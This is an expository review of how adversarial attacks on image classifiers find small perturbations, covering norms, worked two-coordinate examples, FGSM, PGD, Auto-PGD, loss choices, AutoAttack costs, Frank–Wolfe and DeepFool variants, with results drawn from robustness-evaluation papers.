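# Efficient adversarial attacks on classifiers: finding small perturbations with few iterations and queries

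## Adversarial examples and the cost of finding them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale that a neural network labels "turtle" after a faint change to its pixels. The change is called a perturbation, and a procedure that searches for one is called an adversarial attack.

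NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces research on this weakness to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 papers on spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently worked out how to find adversarial examples by optimisation, using the model's gradients.

Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. An early leaderboard at RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, includes a normally trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. When an attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the network's accuracy falls to 0.00%. Training on attacked images helps a good deal. The most robust model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the same test correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. But measured accuracy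 under attack depends on how well the attack searches. An attack that stops too soon makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and a thorough search can take thousands of passes through the model for every image.

### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes one score for each class. The scores may be raw values (logits) or probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score.

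For an attack, the useful quantity is a difference of scores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define it for a changed input x′ as

S(x′) = (highest score among the other classes) − (score of the original class).

The label changes when S goes from negative to positive. This definition of S is for an untargeted attack, which accepts any new label. A targeted attack aims for one specific label, so S becomes that class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

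The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S is zero. The gradient of S is a list of d slopes, one per coordinate, each giving the rate at which S changes as that coordinate increases. The gradient points in the direction in which S increases fastest. At a point on the boundary, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary and is called the normal.

### Measuring a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the attacked input is x + δ. Four measures of its size are in common use:

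- ℓ0 counts the coordinates that changed, however much each one changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The choice of norm affects how a perturbation changes an image. A small ℓ0 perturbation may change a few pixels completely, while a small ℓ∞ perturbation usually changes nearly all of them by a barely visible amount.

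However small a perturbation is, it must also keep the image's colour values within their valid range. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The simplest way to stay in range is to clip stray values back to 0 or 1, but clipping can undo part of the step that crossed the decision boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) instead builds the range into the calculation of each step, which takes about as much computation as sorting d numbers.

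### A worked example with two coordinates

Take a classifier with two inputs, a and b, and the score

f(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5.

A classifier with score f(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5 labels a point "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" when f is below. At the point (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5, and its normal is (3, 4) everywhere.

How far is (2, 1) from the boundary? For a linear classifier with slopes w, there is an exact answer for every norm ℓp with p of at least 1:

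distance in ℓp = |f(x)| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ℓq is the dual of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) traces the formula to Melachrinoudis (1997). The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds |w·δ| by ‖w‖q times ‖δ‖p. To reach the boundary, δ has to lower the score by 5, so w·δ = −5 and ‖δ‖p is at least 5/‖w‖q. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives the perturbation that attains this minimum in each norm.

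| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance | Perturbation | Boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1 | (−3/5, −4/5) | (7/5, 1/5) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 | (−5/7, −5/7) | (9/7, 2/7) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 | (0, −5/4) | (2, −1/4) |

So the nearest boundary point depends on the norm. In ℓ2 the shortest route runs along the normal. In ℓ∞ both coordinates move by the same amount, and only the signs of the slopes matter: the route follows a sign direction, one whose every coordinate is +1 or −1. In ℓ1 the whole change goes to the coordinate with the steepest slope. (The formula does not cover ℓ0. Here changing one coordinate is enough, so the ℓ0 distance is 1.)

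A limit on the range of the inputs can change which perturbation is smallest. If b cannot fall below 0, the ℓ1 solution in the table is not allowed, because it puts b at −1/4. The smallest allowed perturbation lowers b by 1 and a by 1/3, so its ℓ1 norm is 4/3 instead of 5/4.

The ℓ∞ row may also help explain why images are so easy to attack. Its dual norm adds up the absolute slopes of all the coordinates. With thousands of coordinates, the sum can be large even if every slope is small, and a larger sum means a shorter distance.

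The formula gives only an estimate for neural networks, because they are not linear. Croce and Hein replace f with the difference between two classes' scores, and w with the gradient of that difference at the current point. The estimate is accurate only near that point, so an attack moves, recomputes the estimate and moves again.

### Two goals

A fixed-radius attack starts from a permitted size ε and asks whether any perturbation within it changes the label:

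find δ with S(x + δ) > 0, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]^d.

In practice it pushes S, or some other measure of error, as high as it can within those limits. A smallest-perturbation attack has no radius and looks for the nearest point on the boundary:

minimise ‖δ‖p, subject to S(x + δ) ≥ 0 and x + δ in [0, 1]^d.

In the worked example, a fixed-radius attack in ℓ∞ fails at ε = 0.70 and succeeds at ε = 0.72. A smallest-perturbation attack returns 5/7, about 0.714, which is enough to determine the outcome at both radii.

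Over a whole test set, a fixed-radius attack gives the robust accuracy at ε, which is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. A smallest-perturbation attack gives the robust accuracy at every radius, which can be plotted as a robustness curve. The full curve is useful because two models' curves can cross. Risse and colleagues compared adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a training method that has a provable guarantee. Adversarial training had the lower error at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 (38% against 43%) but the higher error at 4/255 (68% against 57%).

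Neither problem has a practical exact solution for large networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model is vulnerable at that input, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Similarly, the distance that a smallest-perturbation attack returns can be longer than the true minimum but never shorter. This makes attacks fairly easy to compare, because on the same model and images, the one that finds shorter distances is closer to the minimum, even though the minimum itself is unknown.

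### The usual test sets and radii

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes, and at the common image size of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528.

RobustBench allows perturbations of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. (It also uses 8/255 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.) Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, fill in the remaining norms:

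| Test set | Coordinates | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

These changes are small. Risse and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.27 apart in ℓ∞, more than eight times the permitted 8/255. The radii in different norms are not equivalent, so a result in one norm is weak evidence about the result in another. A perturbation that shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius for the same images.

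RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop for each classification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make gradient attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard is therefore useful for comparing attacks on the models it accepts, but is a poor guide to how well those attacks work on the types it excludes.

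### Three levels of access

The effort an attack takes depends heavily on what the tester can see. A tester who has the model's code and weights can compute gradients and use them in a gradient attack, often called white-box. In a score-based attack, the tester sees only the scores the model returns for each input. In a label-only attack, which NIST calls decision-based, the tester sees only the predicted class. People often group the last two as black-box attacks.

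In the worked example, a gradient attack at (2, 1) computes the score, 5, and the slopes, (3, 4), and the formula then gives the nearest boundary point. A score-based attack has to work out the slopes from scores alone. It can query (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1), get scores of 5, 5.3 and 5.4, and conclude that the slopes are 3 and 4. That takes three queries for two coordinates. The same method needs 3,073 queries for one gradient on CIFAR-10 and 150,529 on ImageNet, and a network's gradient changes from point to point.

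In a label-only attack at (2, 1), the tester sees only the label "positive". Suppose the tester also knows that (0, 1) is "negative". The tester repeatedly halves the interval between these points, trying (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 1), and gets "positive", "positive" and "negative". The boundary must lie between the last two points; in fact it is at a = 1/3. The ray distance, which is the distance from (2, 1) to the boundary in this direction, is therefore 5/3. The nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is 1 away, but these labels don't show where it is.

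According to NIST, the main challenge for black-box attacks is reducing the number of queries, and recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. For an ImageNet image, that is less than one query per 150 coordinates, so an attack that succeeds with so few queries cannot be estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time.

### Iterations, queries and running time

Papers report the cost of an attack in several units, and an attack can look cheap in one and expensive in another.

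An iteration is one update of the perturbation. Iterations have to run one after another, so their number limits how far extra hardware can speed up a single attack. The number of iterations is an unreliable measure of total work, because the work per iteration differs greatly between attacks.

A query is one input submitted to the model. For gradient attacks, each pass through the network conventionally counts as one query, whether it is a forward pass, which computes the scores, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. A plain gradient attack makes one of each per iteration, so 100 iterations use 200 queries. Croce and Hein's attack makes two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end, so 100 iterations from a single starting point require 303 queries. A single iteration of a label-only attack can take hundreds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony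 and colleagues, 2024), which compares 102 implementations of gradient attacks, therefore gave each attack the same allowance of 2,000 passes per image and did not restrict how the passes were divided.

Recording forward and backward passes separately is useful because a backward pass usually takes longer and black-box attacks cannot make one. Separate counts also reveal inefficient code. Cinà and colleagues ran two libraries' versions of DeepFool, an early smallest-perturbation attack, against CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2. One averaged 256 forward and 255 backward passes and took 21 seconds. The other averaged 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes, took 318 seconds, and found worse perturbations.

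An attack that makes fewer passes does not necessarily run faster. In the same ℓ2 tests, APGD and DDN tied on the quality of their perturbations, but APGD took 709 seconds to make 1,530 passes, while DDN took 278 seconds to make 1,996. Running time depends heavily on the implementation and on how many inputs the hardware can process together. Chen and colleagues designed their label-only attack to send most of its queries in batches, which makes it faster than the older Boundary Attack, and it also needs fewer queries. Times from different machines are hardly comparable, so query counts are safer for comparing results across papers.

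The number of queries matters more directly when the model is behind someone else's interface, because the provider may charge for each query or limit how many a user can send per minute.

These figures mean little without the size of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed three methods on a CIFAR-10 network in 2015. A one-step method took 0.18 seconds per image, and its perturbations averaged 12% of the image's own ℓ2 length. The optimisation method from 2013 averaged 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds, while DeepFool averaged 2.3% in 1.1 seconds. A tester who relied on the one-step method would have overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by a factor of about five.

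## With gradients: attacking within a fixed distance

The one-step method in those timings was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse for the correct label y, and sets

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Every coordinate moves by the full radius ε, up or down depending on the sign of its slope. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass.

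In the linear example, the score 3a + 4b − 5 has slopes (3, 4), so FGSM lowers both coordinates. With ε = 0.8 it moves from (2, 1) to (1.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.6, so the label changes. With ε = 0.7 it reaches (1.3, 0.3), where the score is 0.1, so the attack fails. No attack could succeed with ε = 0.7, because the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 5/7 ≈ 0.714. On a linear score, FGSM achieves the largest possible drop, which is ε times the dual norm of the slopes.

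One step is often enough to fool an ordinary network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly. FGSM cut this to 6.4%. Adversarially trained classifiers resist a single step much better, and testing them with FGSM can badly overstate their robustness.

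### Why several steps work better

The gradient describes the loss only near the current point. Suppose an attack starts at (0, 0) with an ℓ∞ radius of 1, and succeeds wherever

S(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab − 1

is positive. (Ignore the pixel range for now.) The slopes at the start are (2, 1), so FGSM goes to (1, 1). There S is −1, the same as at the start. An attack with steps of 0.5 goes first to (0.5, 0.5), where the slopes are (0.5, −0.5). The second coordinate should now go down, so the next step leads to (1, 0), where S = 1, and the attack succeeds.

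Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way. Each iteration computes a new gradient, takes a step of size α and projects the result back into the permitted set:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))).

Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. In the example, a third step would land outside the ball, at (1.5, −0.5). The projection Π moves it back to (1, −0.5), where S = 2. In ℓ∞, projection just clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the pixel range. In ℓ2, the usual method shrinks the perturbation to length ε and then clips the pixels.

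The step size has to suit the radius. N steps of size α move each coordinate by at most Nα, so a few small steps may not reach the edge of the ball. On cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD was weaker than FGSM with steps of 0.01 and stronger only with steps of 0.05 or more. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of images correctly without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

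PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, so a tester can run it several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues measured what this gains on an adversarially trained MNIST network:

| Steps per run | Runs | Total iterations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Fifty times as many iterations lowered the accuracy by 3.9 points. The team also attacked individual images, each from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

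But a short PGD run can stop far from those maxima. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. After 10 steps, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. After 200 steps, that fell to 8.4%, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 points between 10 and 200 steps. Using 200 steps instead of 10 raised the total computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

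Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse (the rank correlation was −0.006). Huang and colleagues found a better predictor by measuring how much further the 10-step attack lowered the correct class's lead than a single step did, then dividing this by the drop that the linear formula predicts. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later collapse. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points in the longer test. If a tester could run that test on only 11 networks, choosing them by this ratio would find 11 of the 17, while choosing by 10-step accuracy would find 5.

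### Saving iterations

PGD uses the direction of the gradient but ignores its size. In ℓ∞ it takes the signs, and in ℓ2 it divides the gradient by its length. Gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude between images, and ignoring size lets one step size work for all of them. But the steps don't shrink near a maximum, so the attack can jump back and forth across it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that such steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, and proposes scaling each step by the gradients accumulated so far. A simpler remedy is momentum, which adds part of the attack's previous move to the current one and so reduces the jumping back and forth.

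An attack can also save iterations by stopping as soon as an image's label changes, which helps most on the weakest models. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs against three versions of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The ordinary version mostly failed at the first step. A version trained against perturbations of 0.1 failed at scattered points during the run, and one trained against 0.2 often withstood all 20 steps.

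It is harder to decide when to stop attacking an image if the attack has not yet succeeded. The average loss in Durgule's runs levelled off before step 20, but a flat loss can also mean that the step size is too large to make progress.

### Choosing the loss

The usual training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If z_i is the logit of class i, the model's probability for that class is p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}, and

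CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^{z_j}.

Cross-entropy saturates when the model is very confident. With two classes, its gradient is (1 − p_y) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. If the correct class's logit is larger by 5, that factor is about 0.007, which is harmless because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. If it is larger by 110, the factor is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't move. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted labels.

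*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients vanished in nearly every coordinate. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

Cross-entropy has another problem, which also affects less confident models. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the label depends on whether another class has a higher probability. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two perturbed versions of one image. In version A, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the most probable other class has 20.24%. In version B, the correct class has 34.74% and the other class has 57.45%. Only version B changes the label, even though version A has the higher cross-entropy.

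The margin loss avoids both problems. It is the quantity S from the previous section, computed from logits:

margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.

Carlini and Wagner introduced a version of this loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) shows that the loss equals the sum of two cross-entropy terms, one that lowers the correct class's score and one that raises the rival's. The log Σ parts cancel, leaving a difference of logits.

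The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference, giving the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding one to them, leaves DLR unchanged. For the two images from Liu and colleagues, the three losses are:

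| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1.196 | −0.402 | −0.358 | Unchanged |
| Version B | 1.057 | 0.503 | 0.135 | Changed |

DLR needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) could not use it in full against two-class models that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot. Cross-entropy gave zero gradients on those models, so the paper used only the numerator of DLR, which is the margin loss.

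For a targeted attack on class t, Croce and Hein replace the numerator with z_t − z_y and the denominator with z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2. Trying several targets takes more computation, but it often finds adversarial examples that an untargeted attack misses. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs were stronger than five untargeted ones.

### Auto-PGD

PGD leaves the tester to choose a step size, and the best choice varies between models. Auto-PGD (APGD), also by Croce and Hein, needs only the number of iterations. It works as follows:

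1. Set the step size η to 2ε, so that the first moves can cross the whole ball.
2. Take a normalised gradient step from x_k and project it, giving a point z. Then move to Π(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})), where the last term is momentum.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, decide whether to halve η. APGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
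5. After halving η, return to the best point and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores the ball with large steps early on, then refines the best point found with smaller ones.

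Because this schedule depends on the planned number of iterations, a tester who can run only 25 should set APGD to 25 rather than stop a 100-iteration run early. Longer runs increase the loss more slowly at first but reach a higher final loss.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at equal numbers of iterations on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the models' average accuracy under attack (lower means a stronger attack). The PGD results use the setting that most often did best.

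| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The loss made more difference than the step-size schedule. Replacing PGD with APGD gained between 0.8 and 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR gained more than 4. For ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss hardly mattered. The margin loss was close to DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

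### The ℓ1 version

In ℓ1, the steepest step for a linear score changes only one coordinate, as in the linear example. This works poorly on images because a pixel value can change by at most 1, so using up the CIFAR-10 radius of 12 requires changing at least 12 coordinates. Croce and Hein (2021) calculate in *Mind the Box* that the steepest permitted step changes roughly 2ε coordinates on average, or about 24 at this radius.

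Projection is also harder in ℓ1. Earlier attacks projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped to the pixel range, which can leave much of the permitted change unused. For example, with a two-pixel image (0.9, 0.5), a radius of 0.5 and a proposed point (1.7, 0.8), projecting onto the ball gives (1.4, 0.5). Clipping then gives (1, 0.5), a total change of only 0.1. The point nearest the proposed one that meets both limits is (1, 0.8), a total change of 0.4. Croce and Hein's method finds this point directly and takes about as long as the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

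ℓ1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates at each step. At regular checkpoints it resets that number to two-thirds of the number of coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far. It also adjusts the step size between ε and ε/10.

The full attack spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε. Before moving to a smaller ball, it projects the result onto that ball. Croce and Hein varied the number of iterations on two CIFAR-10 models. On both, a simpler version without the larger balls did better in 25 iterations than earlier PGD attacks did in 100.

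### AutoAttack and its cost

Since different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The standard code runs each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so testing a weak model takes less computation than testing a robust one.

The table lists the attacks in order, with the approximate number of passes for an image that survives every attack. FAB is a smallest-perturbation attack, and Square Attack is a score-based attack that uses random search. The last two columns give the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 models, one by Engstrom and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues, under each attack alone.

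| Attack | Effort | Passes | Engstrom | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 | 51.72% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 1,800 | 49.32% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 2,700 | 49.81% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 58.12% | 20.44% |
| All four | | 9,700 | 49.25% | 18.50% |

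On the Engstrom model, the last two attacks account for about four-fifths of the passes and lower the accuracy by at most 0.07 points. On the Xiao model, whose gradients are misleading, FAB finds no adversarial examples and Square Attack causes most of the drop in accuracy, so the last stage is useful as a safeguard for such models.

AutoAttack was tested on 49 models from published defence papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13. For the other model, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. The ℓ1 version of AutoAttack has the same four parts but uses five runs for each of the two APGD stages. It reduced one defence's ℓ1 accuracy to 7.6%, compared with the reported 59.63%.

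Some researchers trim AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the iterations from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, on the grounds that vulnerable images are usually misclassified within a few steps and extra steps do little against robust ones. This can go badly wrong for some models, as the ViT-B/16 result of Huang and colleagues shows, though they used PGD with fixed step sizes rather than APGD. It is safer to run the full attack on a small sample first and check that the trimmed version's results match.

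### Frank–Wolfe: avoiding projection

Frank–Wolfe methods stay inside the ball without projecting. At each iteration, the attack finds the point v in the ball where a linear approximation of the loss is highest, and moves part of the way towards it:

δ_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k)δ_k + γ_k v, usually with γ_k = 2/(k + 2).

A weighted average of two points in the ball is also in the ball. Finding v is easy given the gradient g. It is ε · sign(g) in ℓ∞ and εg/‖g‖₂ in ℓ2, and in ℓ1 it puts the whole radius on the coordinate where g is largest in absolute value. The first step has γ = 1, so it goes all the way to v. In ℓ∞ this step is identical to FGSM, as *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out.

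Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared these methods with PGD in ℓ1. They attacked a simple linear classifier on MNIST and two networks on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images. On the smaller network, ResNet-56, ten iterations at the largest radius gave:

| Attack | Accuracy (94.37% before attack) | Time per image | Coordinates changed |
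|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 1,305 ms | 2,957 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 92.08% | 12.8 ms | 2.8 |

Variants with momentum or with steps away from poor earlier choices did no better than the plain method.

These results are weak evidence that Frank–Wolfe is the better attack. The largest radius was 64/255, about one forty-eighth of the usual 12, so neither method did much damage. PGD changed nearly every coordinate, which is a poor strategy in ℓ1, and the comparison did not include ℓ1-APGD.

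The hundredfold difference in speed is also doubtful, since both methods need one gradient per iteration. On the larger network, a vision transformer, five iterations took 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe and 2.09 with PGD. The ten-iteration accuracies for Frank–Wolfe on that network are identical to those for ResNet-56 at every radius, which looks like a copying error. After five iterations, the accuracies for the two methods differed by only 0.07 points.

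### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes to a few pixels?

ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a small number of coordinates. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether they have to. They kept the total ℓ1 radius fixed, at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet, and added a cap on the change to any single coordinate. The caps ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255. They ran ℓ1-APGD, an older PGD attack called SLIDE and a smallest-perturbation attack called FMN against six ordinary model and dataset pairs, with 100 steps each.

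In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less. At the tightest such cap, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest single change fell by 80%. Shirian and colleagues also found that the perturbation became more spread out. Their measure of spread, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. It equals the number of changed coordinates when all the changes are the same size.

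The attack has to apply the distance cap at every step. When Shirian and colleagues clipped only the finished perturbations on a CIFAR-10 model, the success rate was 45 points lower for ℓ1-APGD and 88 points lower for FMN than with the cap built in. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation when the attack can no longer compensate elsewhere.

In some cases the cap made an attack more successful. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed many that would have worked. More computation narrows such gaps. On a different ImageNet model, going from one run to five cut the capped attack's lead from 4 points to 2. A tester whose ℓ1 attack seems weak could therefore also try a capped run, which adds little computation.

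Results were less consistent on adversarially trained models. With a cap of 32/255, ℓ1-APGD kept over 95% of its success on a model trained to resist ℓ1 attacks. On two models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it kept less than 95% under every cap tested.

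## With gradients: finding the smallest perturbation

Finding the smallest perturbation is harder than attacking within a fixed radius, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. A fixed-radius attack must stay inside a ball, and a simple calculation moves the point back inside after any step. The smallest-perturbation problem instead requires the model to misclassify the input, and the set of misclassified inputs has no simple shape to project onto.

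Attacks use the gradient of the score difference S, which changes gradually with the input. The label has no useful gradient because it stays constant until the input crosses the decision boundary and then jumps. Following the gradient of the perturbation's size downhill only leads back to the original image. Attacks differ mainly in how they balance raising S against keeping the perturbation small.

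### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat. From the current point, it takes the shortest step that would bring the score f to zero if the model were linear:

x_{t+1} = x_t − f(x_t) ∇f(x_t) / ‖∇f(x_t)‖₂².

In the linear example, a single step leads from (2, 1) straight to the nearest boundary point, (1.4, 0.2).

On a network, DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this took fewer than three iterations. They then lengthened the perturbation by 2% because the steps often end on the boundary without crossing it.

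With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class k as |f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖₂ and steps towards the closest. It needs a gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, so the version described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lets the tester choose how many classes to consider. For other norms, DeepFool uses the dual norm of the gradient.

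The average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's ℓ2 norm on one ImageNet network and 0.19% on another. FGSM needed 3.5% and 4.7% on the same networks, at the smallest radius that fooled 90% of the images.

DeepFool can still find a perturbation much larger than necessary. For example, an attack on the curved score from the previous section, S(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab − 1, starts at (0, 0) and succeeds when S is positive. The first step leads to (0.4, 0.2), where S = −0.24. The second leads to (0.568, 0.176), where S = 0.012, and the attack stops at an ℓ2 distance of 0.595. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.48, −0.09), 0.489 from the start. Each step was short, but the two steps went in different directions, and DeepFool does not go back to look for a shorter direct path to the boundary.

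### SuperDeepFool

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations for two properties that the smallest perturbation must have. The first is that it ends exactly on the boundary, so shortening it at all should restore the original label. However, many of DeepFool's perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network still fooled it after being shortened by almost a tenth.

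The smallest perturbation is also parallel to the normal to the decision boundary, because sideways movement adds length without bringing the input closer to the boundary. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal should therefore be 1. For DeepFool it was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WideResNet-28-10.

SuperDeepFool adds a correction. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, the attack computes the normal w at that point and keeps only the part of the perturbation δ that lies along it:

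δ ← (δ·w / ‖w‖₂²) w.

If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the correction. It stops when a corrected perturbation changes the label.

In the curved example, the normal where DeepFool stopped is (1.472, −0.704). The correction moves the attack to (0.394, −0.188), where S = −0.178. One more DeepFool step reaches (0.463, −0.193), at a distance of 0.502. A second round of correction and DeepFool reduces the distance to 0.489, the true minimum to three decimal places.

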